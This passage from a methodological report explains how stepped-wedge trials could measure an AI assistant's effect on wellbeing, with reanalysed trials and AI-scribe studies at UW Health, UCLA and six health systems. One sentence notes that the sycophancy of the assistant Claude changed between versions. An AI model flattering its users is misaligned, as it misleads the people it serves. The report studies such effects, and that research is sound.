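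The lottery does not prevent recruitment bias either, since different kinds of residents may answer the survey once their town has the assistant. Researchers can reduce this bias by drawing their samples from a population register and not mentioning the assistant in the invitation.

### Anticipation and delays

People who know the assistant is coming may change their behaviour before it arrives. Staff who hear in January that they will get an AI assistant in April may spend three months worrying about their jobs. Statisticians call this an anticipation effect, and it is a problem because the Hussey–Hughes model treats the months before access as a normal period without the intervention.

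In the table of weights, each group's last quarter before access has a negative weight, and the four weights add up to −0.90. If worry lowers life satisfaction by 0.04 in that quarter, the estimate rises by 0.036, from −0.05 to about −0.01. The worry is a harm of the rollout, but it makes the assistant look almost harmless. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that with four groups, the error is always 0.6 to 1.0 times the size of the anticipation effect and has the opposite sign. Adding towns does not shrink the error.

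The simplest remedy is to keep each town's date secret until shortly before its step. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that clusters may want to know their date so they can prepare. Secrecy is therefore hard in a hospital or company that has to train its staff. It should be easier with an app that residents can start using the same day, though they may still read about the trial in the news.

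Analysts can also add a term to the model for the quarter before access. This makes the estimate less precise, and Wang, Chen and colleagues found that it can increase the error if the assistant's effect changes with time since its introduction. Concealing the dates seems better where possible.

Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) warn in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* that it may be difficult to keep to a random schedule. Suppose group 3 receives the assistant a quarter late. If analysts use the planned dates, they count quarter 4 as a quarter with access although the group had none, and the estimate shrinks from −0.05 to −0.04.

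Using the actual dates would correct this but would also bring back selection. Towns may start late because their council is in crisis or their budget has been cut, and either could affect how residents feel. Most trialists therefore analyse clusters by their planned dates and accept an estimate that is somewhat too close to zero.

### Can analysts rely on before-and-after comparisons?

Statisticians disagree about how much an analysis should rely on comparing clusters with their own past. Thompson, Fielding and colleagues (2017), in *Bias and inference from misspecified mixed‐effect models in stepped wedge trial analysis*, point out that the lottery randomises only the vertical comparisons, between clusters in the same period. The horizontal comparisons, within a cluster over time, are ordinary before-and-after comparisons. Analysts can correct them for season only if seasonal changes in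 the waiting clusters are a good guide to those in the others.

In simulated trials with 75 clusters and a yes-or-no outcome, a version of the Hussey–Hughes model gave estimates that were wrong by up to 50% when the period effects or the intervention's effect varied between clusters and the model did not allow for this variation. The model also gave the horizontal comparisons a large weight.

Their simulations imitated a well-known trial of deworming in 75 Kenyan schools. One group of schools began treating pupils in the first year, another in the second, and the last group did not treat them during the trial. In a reanalysis, treatment multiplied the odds of attending school by 1.48 in the first year and by 1.23 in the second. The standard model gave a combined estimate of 1.82, although one would expect a value between the two.

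The problem probably comes from the group that switched between the two years, the only one the model could compare with its own past. In the untreated schools, attendance fell from about 87% to 68% between the years, and fell much more in some schools than in others. A single period effect for all schools was therefore a poor description of what would have happened without treatment.

*The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, which defends the original trial, leaves out the switching group. Attendance was still 5.94 percentage points higher in the schools that treated pupils in both years than in those that treated them in neither (P = 0.036). This is good evidence that the benefit was not just an artefact of before-and-after comparisons, but it does not show that the figure of 1.82 is correct.

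One way to avoid the problem is to use only vertical comparisons, as Thompson, Davey and colleagues (2018) propose in *Robust analysis of stepped wedge trials using cluster‐level summaries within periods*. The analyst calculates an average for each town in each quarter, then subtracts the mean of the waiting towns from the mean of the towns with access. In the worked example this gives −0.05 in each of quarters 2, 3 and 4, and quarters 1 and 5 drop out. The analyst then averages the quarterly differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

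The analyst uses a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain the result. A computer reshuffles which towns belong to which group, recalculates the estimate as if that had been the real lottery, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 20 of the 1,000 shuffles give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one, the P-value is 0.02. The analyst does not need to know how strongly a town's results are correlated from quarter to quarter, because every shuffle keeps each town's history intact.

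The test needs enough towns to be able to produce a small P-value. Twenty towns can be assigned to four groups of five in about 11.7 billion ways. Four towns in four groups have only 24 possible orders, so the P-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. With three towns, the minimum is about 0.17, however large the effect is.

Thompson, Davey and colleagues reanalysed a Brazilian trial in which 14 laboratories switched to a new tuberculosis test, two each month. The original report, which did not adjust for time trends, found no evidence that the new test reduced bad outcomes such as death or patients abandoning treatment. The reanalysis used the within-period method, which compares laboratories only within the same month. By this method, bad outcomes were an estimated 4.8 percentage points less common with the new test (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 10.0), with monthly differences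 ranging from a 1.7-point increase to a 10-point reduction. On the same data, the odds of a bad outcome were 22% lower by the within-period method (P = 0.02) and 17% lower by the Hussey–Hughes model (P = 0.10). The two estimates are close, so the choice of method mainly affected the apparent strength of the evidence.

In that trial, unusually, the vertical method gave the stronger evidence. It is normally much less precise, because it doesn't use each cluster's earlier data. In the researchers' simulations where seasonal effects were the same in every cluster, the variance of its estimates was 1.6 to 6.2 times that of the standard models, so a trial would need roughly that many times as many clusters to reach the same precision. With 33 clusters starting in 11 groups and an ICC of 0.08, the vertical method detected a real effect 32% of the time, compared with 93% for the Hussey–Hughes model.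 With an ICC of 0.02, the figures were 78% and 96%.

The comparison changed in simulations where seasonal patterns varied between clusters, based on English records of how many people accepted a health check in each local authority. At the higher ICC, the Hussey–Hughes model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 60% to 77% of the time, which means much of its apparent precision was false. A more flexible model, with a random effect for each cluster in each period, came closer to 95% but still fell below it in most of the smaller trials. The vertical method's intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time in every scenario.

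Wang, Wang and Li defend the model-based approach by proving that, in a large enough trial, a linear model of this kind gives the right answer even if it misdescribes how results within a town are correlated, provided that it correctly describes how the treatment effect varies over time. Their proof assumes that towns receive the intervention in random order, that it has no effect before it starts, and that it does not influence who is surveyed. It also requires a robust standard error, calculated from how much the towns' results deviate from the model.

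The 2017 simulations may not conflict with this result, because they used a yes-or-no outcome and a logistic model, to which the proof does not directly apply. For an average on a scale from 0 to 10, analysts can use a linear model, and the estimate should then be sound in a large trial even if towns have somewhat different seasons. The confidence interval is a greater worry, since robust standard errors are unreliable when there are few towns. In simulations with 30 clusters that Wang presented, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 91% of the time.

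Analysts can also combine the two approaches by estimating the effect with the Hussey–Hughes model and testing it with permutations. This keeps the information from each town's past, and the P-value no longer depends on assumptions about correlation. For a trial of an AI assistant in 10 or 20 towns, this combination is probably the best option. Davey and Thompson (2015), in *Assessing sensitivity to assumptions in mixed effects analyses of stepped-wedge trials*, recommend also calculating the vertical estimate as a check. If the model gives −0.05 and the vertical comparisons give +0.10, the difference may be noise, but researchers should find out whether the season affected some towns differently before they blame the assistant.

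## What goes wrong when the effect changes over time or the assistant is updated?

The worked example in the last section assumed that the assistant lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 points as soon as it arrives, and by the same amount from then on. The Hussey–Hughes model also assumes an immediate and unchanging effect, so it is called a constant-effect model. This assumption is reasonable for some interventions. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a surgical safety checklist, which should work from the first day. An AI assistant seems closer to another of the paper's examples, an exercise programme for depression, which may need weeks or months to have its full effect.

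Part of an assistant's early effect may be novelty, which wears off. Learning strengthens the effect over months, as people find out which tasks an assistant does well and when not to trust it. Habit and displacement probably develop more slowly. Someone who asks an assistant for advice every evening may, after a year, have stopped phoning the people they used to ask.

Some evidence supports the slow part. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for initial companionship use. At follow-up, the more engaged users spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing. That fits displacement,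 but the researchers measured engagement, time with other people and follow-up wellbeing in the same survey, so people who had lost friends may have turned to the chatbot afterward. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, and in a trial the effect on a town would also shrink as residents stopped using the assistant.

Short experiments would miss most of this. The experiment in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted three weeks, and the earlier studies of the same kind lasted three to five.

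### The effect as a curve

A stepped-wedge trial involves two measures of time. Calendar time starts with the study and is the same for every town, while exposure time starts when a town gets the assistant. In quarter 5 of the example, group 1 is in its fourth quarter of access and group 4 is in its first. Kenny and colleagues use the term "effect curve" for the effect plotted against exposure time. A constant-effect model assumes that this curve is flat.

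Suppose instead that an assistant is fun at first and then slowly crowds out other people. It changes average wellbeing in a town by +0.10 standard deviations (SD) in the first quarter of access, +0.05 in the second, −0.05 in the third and −0.15 in the fourth. (The SD measures how widely people's scores are spread. If it is 2 points on the scale from 0 to 10, then 0.10 SD is 0.2 points.) The effects then fall on the grid like this:

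| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | **+0.10** | **+0.05** | **−0.05** | **−0.15** |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | **+0.10** | **+0.05** | **−0.05** |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **+0.10** | **+0.05** |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **+0.10** |

The mean of the four effects, −0.0125 SD, is the time-averaged effect over one year of access, which most people would expect a trial to report. A government that plans to keep the assistant for a decade should care more about the effect at the end of the curve, −0.15 SD, and whether the curve is still falling.

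### How a slow harm becomes a reported benefit

Kenny and colleagues proved that, on average over many repetitions of the trial, the constant-effect estimate equals a weighted sum of the effects along the curve. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. Each one is the sum of the bold weights for one quarter of access in the last section's table. The first quarter's weight is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.90, and the second, third and fourth quarters' weights are 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15.

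For a trial with Q steps, the weight on the effect in the s-th period of access is

w(s) = 6(s − Q − 1) × [(1 + 2φQ)s − (1 + φ + φQ)Q] / [Q(Q + 1)(φQ² + 2Q − φQ − 2)]

Here φ (phi) is the share of the variation in town averages that comes from lasting differences between towns:

φ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + individual variance / n)

and n is the number of people surveyed per town in each period. With four steps and φ = 0.5, the weight on the fourth quarter of access is 6 × (−1) × (20 − 14) / 240 = −0.15. The table applies the formula to the slow harm.

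| Quarter of access | True effect (SD) | Weight if φ = 0 | Weight if φ = 0.5 | Weight if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Second | +0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Fourth | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| Average effect, then expected estimates | −0.0125 | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.15 |

When φ is 0.5 or 1, the model estimates a benefit larger than the assistant produced in any quarter, even though the assistant causes harm that develops slowly. This happens because a negative weight times a harmful effect is a positive number. Doubling the fourth-quarter harm would make the estimated benefit even larger.

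The error arises mainly in quarter 5, when every town has the assistant. Group 1 is then 0.25 SD below group 4 because it has had the assistant for longer. The constant-effect model assumes that the assistant affects both groups equally, so it attributes part of this gap to group 1's towns being less happy even without the assistant. Those towns were nevertheless doing better than all the others in quarter 2, so the model attributes a large benefit to the assistant in that quarter.

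Surveying more people in each town makes the problem slightly worse. With an ICC of 0.01, φ is about 0.5 with 100 people per town per quarter and about 0.91 with 1,000. The expected estimate rises from +0.13 to almost +0.15, and its confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. The permutation test from the last section can show that the assistant has some effect, but it doesn't correct the estimate's sign.

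Using only vertical comparisons, which compare towns in the same quarter, removes the negative weights but not the error. If quarters 2, 3 and 4 are weighted 30%, 40% and 30% as before, the estimate is +0.07. No towns are still waiting for access in quarter 5, so these comparisons never include a town in its fourth quarter of access, when the harm is greatest.

By contrast, the constant-effect model underestimates a benefit that grows slowly. If people need time to learn and the effects are 0, +0.05, +0.10 and +0.15 SD, the expected estimate at φ = 1 is −0.025, even though the effect is never negative. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026) prove in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* that when the effect curve is a straight line and φ is close to 1, the model estimates the line's height half a period after people get the assistant, however long the trial lasts. A two-year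 trial with quarterly surveys would therefore estimate the effect at about six weeks.

Kenny and colleagues reanalysed two trials. In the first, twelve Australian hospital wards stopped providing weekend services such as physiotherapy. The constant-effect model estimated that patients' stays became 12% longer. A model that let the effect change over time estimated an average increase of 26%, and its estimates were above 12% throughout.

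The second was the Washington State trial of treatment for sexual partners, for which Hussey and Hughes had written their model. The constant-effect model estimated that the programme lowered the odds of infection by 5%, while the more flexible model estimated that it raised them by 17% on average. Both confidence intervals included no effect, so the programme may have done nothing.

Kenny and colleagues recommend against using the constant-effect model for a trial's main result unless there are good reasons to expect an immediate and lasting effect. That advice seems right for AI assistants. (Economists have found a similar weighting problem in rollouts that nobody randomised.)

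### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is the exposure-time model. It replaces the single treatment effect θ with a separate effect for each period since the assistant was introduced (δ₁, δ₂ and so on) and keeps the rest of the Hussey–Hughes model. Analysts then average the estimates. In the slow-harm example, this gives the correct value of −0.0125 on average.

Estimating the effect in the fourth quarter of access takes two stages, because no town is still waiting when group 1 reaches that point. In quarter 2 of the study, group 1 is 0.10 SD above the waiting towns, so the effect in the first quarter of access is +0.10. In quarter 5, group 1 is 0.25 SD below group 4, which is then in its first quarter of access. If the first quarter of access still adds 0.10, group 1's effect is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. Each stage adds random error. The calculation also assumes that the first quarter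 of access has the same effect whenever it happens, and an update to the assistant could easily change that effect.

Allowing for an effect that changes over time takes a larger trial. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies with time*, calculated that keeping a 90% chance of detecting the same effect commonly required a trial 1.5 to 3 times as large, and 5 times or more in some designs where towns differ a lot and also drift up and down independently from one period to the next. In some of those designs, adding people in each town could not have been enough, and only adding towns would have helped.

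A preprint of the same paper (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail for designs with four clusters per step and a true effect of 0.05 SD. Most of these trials had to be about 2.3 to 2.8 times as large with the exposure-time model as with a constant-effect analysis, so a trial that needed 20,000 survey answers would instead need about 46,000 to 56,000.

How much a trial must grow depends heavily on which part of the curve researchers want to know. These are the preprint's figures for six steps, 24 clusters and an ICC of 0.05:

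| Effect to estimate | People per cluster in each period |
|---|---|
| First period of access | about 100 |
| Average of periods 1 to 3 | about 100 |
| Average of periods 1 to 6 | about 200 |
| Average of periods 4 to 6 | about 400 |
| Sixth period of access | nearly 800 |

With 24 clusters and seven survey rounds, surveying 100 people per cluster yields 16,800 answers, and surveying 800 yields 134,400. All six groups of clusters go through a first period of access during the trial, but only one group reaches a sixth. This is unfortunate when studying an assistant, because novelty would appear in the early periods, where estimating the effect takes fewer answers, and displacement would appear in the later periods, where it takes more.

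Researchers can gain precision by assuming that the effect follows a smooth curve over time, as a spline model does, instead of letting it take any value in each period. Kenny and colleagues found that a spline hardly improves the estimate of the overall average but makes the estimates for single periods considerably more precise, especially late ones. If an assistant slowly displaces friends, the effect would probably follow a smooth curve, so a spline suits this question fairly well.

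A more common shortcut is to drop the data from a transition (or washout) period after each step and assume that the effect is constant afterwards. A variant, the delayed-constant model, keeps the early data but estimates a separate effect for them, which uses slightly more of the information. Either approach would handle a novelty effect that fades within weeks, but not an effect that keeps changing. In the slow-harm example at φ = 0.5, a delayed-constant model with a one-quarter washout would give an estimate of about +0.06 SD for the later quarters, when the true average is −0.05 SD.

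Researchers should choose the exposure-time model before they see the data. It is unsafe to test first whether the effect changes and use the simpler constant-effect model if the test finds no change, because the test can miss substantial variation. Halkiewicz and Alexeev examined a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients in 18 health facilities, where the test found no sign of a changing effect. They calculated that if the effect had varied enough for a nominal 95% confidence interval to contain the true average only about half the time, the test would have had a 37% chance of detecting the variation.

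Extra surveys before anyone has the assistant are more useful. In one of the designs in the 2025 preprint, one additional round at the start raised power by about 8% and three raised it by about 18%, because they measure more precisely how towns differed initially. Extra rounds after every town has the assistant add little to the estimate of the average, but they help estimate the late part of the curve because a second group of towns then reaches the longest exposure time.

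### When a new version arrives

An update changes the assistant's effect according to the calendar date rather than how long a town has had access. It usually reaches all the towns with access on the same date, when group 1 may have had the assistant for six months and group 3 for a day. An update can change things that plausibly matter for wellbeing, such as how sycophantic the assistant is, which changed a lot in Claude between Anthropic's two surveys.

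*Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) shows that an exposure-time model can estimate an average effect with the wrong sign if the effect varies with calendar time. A calendar-time model, which estimates a separate effect for each quarter of the study, can also get the sign wrong if the effect varies with exposure time. The constant-effect model is fairly robust when the effect varies with calendar time, but not when it varies with exposure time.

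For example, suppose that access raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD in quarters 2 and 3 in every town that has it. The company releases an update at the start of quarter 4, and from then on access lowers wellbeing by 0.14 SD. The average effect over quarters 2 to 4 is +0.02. At φ = 0.5, the expected estimate from the constant-effect model is +0.03, which is close. The exposure-time model would give −0.01, because long exposures occur only late in the trial and quarter 4 therefore gets three times as much weight as quarter 2. If the update had come in quarter 5, neither model would have detected it, because every town would have received it at the same time and the period effect would have absorbed the change.

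Each model can handle either slow displacement or updates, but is vulnerable to the other. A real assistant would probably have both problems. Analysts could let the effect vary with both time since access and calendar time, but the grid then contains ten separate effects, one for each cell with access. Only the six in quarters 2 to 4 can be estimated, because no towns are still waiting for access in quarter 5. Each of those six estimates would rely on a few towns.

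One option is to freeze the assistant, so that every town uses the same version until the trial ends. Analysts can then use the exposure-time model with more confidence, but the trial measures the effect of a version that may be out of date before the results are published. The effect could also still change with calendar time, because residents may become disappointed with the frozen version or stop using it if rival products improve over the year. A company might also be unwilling to leave known faults unfixed for that long.

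Researchers can also accept updates and record exactly when each version reached each town. They can then compare towns that have had the assistant for equally long but used different versions. In the example above, groups 1 and 2 spent their first quarter of access with the old version and group 3 with the new one. Their first-quarter effects, measured against the towns still waiting, would be +0.10, +0.10 and −0.14. Novelty cannot explain the difference, because all three groups were new to the assistant. But another event in quarter 4 could, such as a wave of layoffs that changed what people used the assistant for.

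To separate the effect of an update from the effects of other events, researchers would have to randomise the versions too. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the schedule matters in trials of two interventions. If every cluster gets the second intervention one period after the first, researchers can't tell a delayed effect of the first from an immediate effect of the second. The same problem would arise if each town got the new version of an assistant exactly one quarter after the old one. Researchers could compare the versions directly if, at each step, half the towns started with the old version and kept it while the other half started with the new one. The company would then have to run both versions for the whole trial, and each comparison would have only half as many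 towns.

The third option is to define the treatment as access to the product as the company maintains it, so that updates are part of the intervention. The trial then estimates the effect of giving towns access, averaged over the versions in use that year. This is probably the most useful definition for a government deciding whether to buy subscriptions, because a subscription includes the updates. But the result is a poor guide to the next version if that one behaves very differently, so the trial should also record which versions were in use.

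The definition doesn't specify the starting point for measuring time, and even the average effect depends on the rollout schedule. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) notes that a simple comparison of treated and untreated people gives more weight to short exposures, so trials with different schedules may estimate different quantities. Two trials of the same assistant could produce different results merely because one introduced it faster.

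Halkiewicz and Alexeev propose keeping some clusters waiting until the last survey is over. Towns with access then have a comparison group in every quarter, including quarter 5, and researchers can estimate all ten effects without assuming that either calendar time or time since access is irrelevant. This design also reduces the precision lost by using the exposure-time model. In a trial with 24 clusters and five periods, that model's variance was 2.27 times that of the constant-effect model in the standard design, 1.52 times with four clusters kept waiting, and 1.29 times with eight. Towns on the waiting list could get the assistant as soon as the trial ended, one quarter later than the last group in the standard design.

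## What has been found where AI assistants were introduced in steps?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have completed a stepped-wedge trial of a general-purpose assistant with the wellbeing of a whole population as its outcome. The closest precedent comes from UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin and Illinois, which gave 66 practitioners an AI scribe in random order. An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then corrects. Clinicians often finish their notes in the evening, and many blame this work for their burnout.

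### The UW Health trial

UW Health had bought licences for a scribe made by the company Abridge, but could not introduce it to everyone at once. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, explain that a stepped wedge suited this constraint and still guaranteed access to all participants. The researchers randomised individual people, so each "cluster" was a single practitioner. The trial began in October 2024 and lasted 24 weeks. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), practitioners received access in week 1, 7 or 13, which gives this grid:

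| | Before the trial | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 people) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 2 (21 people) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 3 (23 people) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two main outcomes came from the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, a questionnaire that UW Health already used with its staff. One score measures fulfilment at work, and the other measures burnout by combining exhaustion with disengagement from other people. Both run from 1 to 5.

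Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe an intention-to-treat analysis that is essentially the Hussey–Hughes model with people in place of towns and an adjustment for medical specialty. The median practitioner used the ambient AI for 71% of notes.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). That is roughly 0.6 SD, judging by the spread of baseline scores within the three waves. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). The researchers did not count this rise as significant, although the interval just excludes zero, because they had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between the two main outcomes. Each outcome therefore needed a P-value below 0.025, and the interval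 for fulfilment implies one between 0.04 and 0.05.

Rethinking Clinical Trials also reports a "20% reduction in burnout". This probably refers to the share of practitioners with high exhaustion, which fell from 56.1% to 35.4% in Afshar and Baumann's slides, a drop of about 20 percentage points. Those shares match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, which suggests that they come from the first and last surveys. If so, the 20% is a before-and-after comparison that doesn't use the trial's randomisation, and the 0.44-point result is better evidence.

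The lottery happened to put unhappier people in wave 3. Before anyone had the scribe, their average burnout score was 2.74, compared with 2.36 in wave 1 and 2.33 in wave 2. An analyst who compared only people within weeks 7 to 12 would therefore have found a benefit of about 0.4 points even if the scribe did nothing. If wave 3 was permanently unhappier, the full model's estimate would be too favourable by only about 0.04 points. If wave 3 had merely had a bad month before the trial, the estimate would be too unfavourable by about 0.07. (Both figures assume a correlation of 0.65 between a person's answers at different times, which the researchers used to plan the trial.)

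An effect that changed over time would be a bigger problem. On the same assumption, the constant-effect estimate gives the first six weeks of access a weight of 1.03, the next six a weight of 0.34, and the third and fourth six-week periods weights of −0.19 each. If the scribe lowered burnout by 0.4 points in the first period, 0.3 in the second, 0.1 in the third and not at all in the fourth, the average benefit over the 24 weeks would be 0.2 points, but the model's estimate would average 0.5.

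Afshar and Baumann looked for this kind of change in an exploratory analysis and found none. That is reassuring, but a trial with 66 people could easily miss some fading of the effect. Everyone had the scribe from week 13, so any estimate of its effect after three months depends on comparing people who had used it longer with people who had just started.

Abridge could also update the scribe without notice, and Afshar and Baumann point out that nobody could guarantee that it worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. The researchers therefore compared two-week trends in visits with and without the scribe on a rolling basis. They reported no drift during the trial.

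A pilot with 20 practitioners shows that such a check can miss a large problem. When practitioners began using the scribe, the note template stopped displaying the diagnoses they had entered, and the share of diagnosis codes supported by the note fell from 79% to 35%. Professional coders found the problem by reading the notes from 797 visits, and a new template fixed it. The rolling check tracked only use and working time, and Afshar and colleagues found no significant change in working time around the date of the fix.

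### Did the scribe save 21 or 30 minutes a day?

Reports of the trial give two figures for the time saved because the researchers measured two things. Time spent writing notes fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 21 minutes (95% confidence interval 10 to 33). "Work outside work", which is time spent in the records system outside clinic hours, fell by 0.50 hours, or 30 minutes (5 to 54). UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, confused the two measures by reporting the 30 minutes as a reduction in documentation time. The two figures also can't be added together, because time spent writing notes outside clinic hours counts towards both.

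The 21-minute reduction in note-writing time is much more reliable than the reduction in work outside work. The researchers had converted all times to an eight-hour working day, which can produce absurdly high values for people with short clinics. Someone who sees patients for two hours and then works for one more hour at home would appear to work four hours outside work per day. After Afshar and Baumann removed the highest 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside work shrank to 0.19 hours (11 minutes) and was no longer significant. Removing the highest 0.5% of note-writing times only changed the reduction in note-writing time from 0.36 to 0.34 hours.

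A much larger study without randomisation found a similar difference. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that AI scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day at five US hospitals followed for more than two years.

### Three designs, similar conclusions

Two other studies of scribes from about the same time used different designs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a parallel trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to usual care from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. The main outcome was time spent on notes, and wellbeing was a secondary outcome.

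Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, analysed surveys from six US health systems that had introduced the Abridge scribe. Clinicians answered before they started using it and again after 30 days. The study had no control group.

| | UW Health | UCLA | Six health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | People still waiting, and own past | Usual-care group | Own answers 30 days earlier |
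| People | 66 | 238 | 263, of whom 186 in the burnout analysis |
| Duration | 24 weeks | About 2 months | 30 days |
| Measure | Exhaustion and disengagement, 1 to 5 | Exhaustion only, 0 to 4 | One question, 1 to 5; burnout means 3 or more |
| Change | −0.44 | −0.32 (DAX), −0.23 (Nabla) | From 51.9% to 38.8% burned out |

The fall from 51.9% to 38.8% looks like the largest result partly because of the cut-off at 3. A clinician who moves from 3 ("I am beginning to burn out") to 2 no longer counts as burned out. Olson and colleagues also report that the average score fell by 0.47 on a 10-point scale, which is about 0.2 points on the original scale from 1 to 5. That is less than half the change at UW Health.

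This does not show that the uncontrolled study was unbiased, because any of several differences between the three studies could hide a bias. The studies asked different questions, and people answered after different lengths of use. UCLA's physicians also used their scribes much less, in 33.5% of visits with DAX and 29.5% with Nabla, which should make an intention-to-treat effect smaller.

The six-system study could be biased in several ways. Clinicians volunteered, their answers were not anonymous, and Abridge itself sent the surveys at five of the six organisations. The follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". Of 451 participants, 272 (60%) completed both surveys. If the scribe had no effect on the other participants, the fall in burnout across all participants would be about 8 percentage points rather than 13. Burnout may also have been falling or rising for reasons unrelated to scribes.

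The two randomised trials deal with that last problem well, because UCLA's usual-care group went through the same Thanksgiving and Christmas as the physicians with scribes, and UW Health had people still waiting for scribes as a comparison group. Both trials found less exhaustion, so season and self-selection into use are unlikely to explain the whole improvement in the six-system study.

None of the three designs controls for expectations. Every participant knew whether they had a scribe, and all burnout scores were self-reported. Volunteers who expected the tool to bring relief may have reported it out of enthusiasm, and people still waiting may have felt worse out of impatience. The UCLA results are consistent with this concern. Nabla reduced time on notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while DAX made no significant difference (a 1.7% reduction, with an interval from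 9.4% less to 5.9% more), yet reported exhaustion fell at least as much with DAX. A scribe may make the work less tiring without making it shorter, as many clinicians describe, or simply having one may have led people to give more positive answers. A stepped wedge cannot distinguish these explanations any better than a parallel trial can.

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed all three studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. They rated the risk of bias as low for UCLA, "some concerns" for UW Health and serious for the six health systems. For burnout, rating UCLA above UW Health, the other randomised trial, seems too generous. They marked down UW Health because its outcomes were unblinded and self-reported, but so were UCLA's burnout scores. Only UCLA's main outcome, time in the records system, came from computer logs.

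In the review, exhaustion fell by an estimated 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58) when the two trials were combined with a study of GPT-4 drafting replies to patients' messages. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new settings, ran from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low and noted that all of it came from voluntary early adopters.

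### From 66 volunteers to a population

The UW Health participants were a small and unusual part of the staff. They had volunteered, agreed to use the tool, owned an Apple device and saw at least 20 patients a week. To plan the trial, the researchers had used survey answers from 1,091 practitioners in the same system, more than sixteen times the number who took part. The trial gives good evidence that a scribe reduces reported burnout among keen, busy clinicians. It provides little evidence about colleagues who distrust the software, and even less about pensioners or students.

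The outcomes were also about work. The researchers asked participants whether work harmed their personal relationships, but neither main outcome measured life satisfaction, loneliness or depression. A scribe does one unpopular task during working hours, while a general-purpose assistant can also take over tasks that people enjoy or learn from, and can replace conversations with friends. There is no reason to expect them to affect wellbeing similarly.

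A trial that randomises individuals also misses much of what happens to everyone else. Suppose a clinic gives half its doctors a scribe and they feel better because they go home earlier. Once every doctor has one, the manager might add patients to each list until everyone goes home as late as before. The trial's result, though correct, would then be a poor prediction of what happens when every doctor has a scribe. Mass General Brigham reports only half an extra visit per week with scribes, so this has hardly happened yet at those five hospitals, but a manager who sees the savings may want more visits.

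Some of the people affected were not in the trial. UW Health used to pay for virtual scribes, who write notes remotely, for 250 practitioners. By January 2026 that number had fallen to 35 and the cost by $4.4 million. If the scribes lost work, their wellbeing may have suffered, but nobody measured it. A trial that randomised whole towns and surveyed a random sample of residents could have included any scribes who lived there.

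Practitioners at UW Health needed a licence to use the scribe, so those still waiting could not start early. A trial of a general-purpose assistant would lack this advantage. After the trial, UW Health expanded the scribe to about 800 users, which left few non-users to compare them with.

### Rollouts in schools

Schools are closer to the kind of cluster a population trial needs, because pupils influence each other and a whole class can start together. *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity* (Bartos, 2026) describes a registered trial of an AI tool in 124 Czech and Slovak schools, with about 3,600 pupils aged 13 and 14. Scio Research, part of a Czech education company, developed the tool, which sets pupils challenges and discusses them to stimulate curiosity. A randomly chosen half of the schools received it in February and March 2026 and had to use it in class for 15 to 60 minutes a week over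 three months. The other half had to wait until September.

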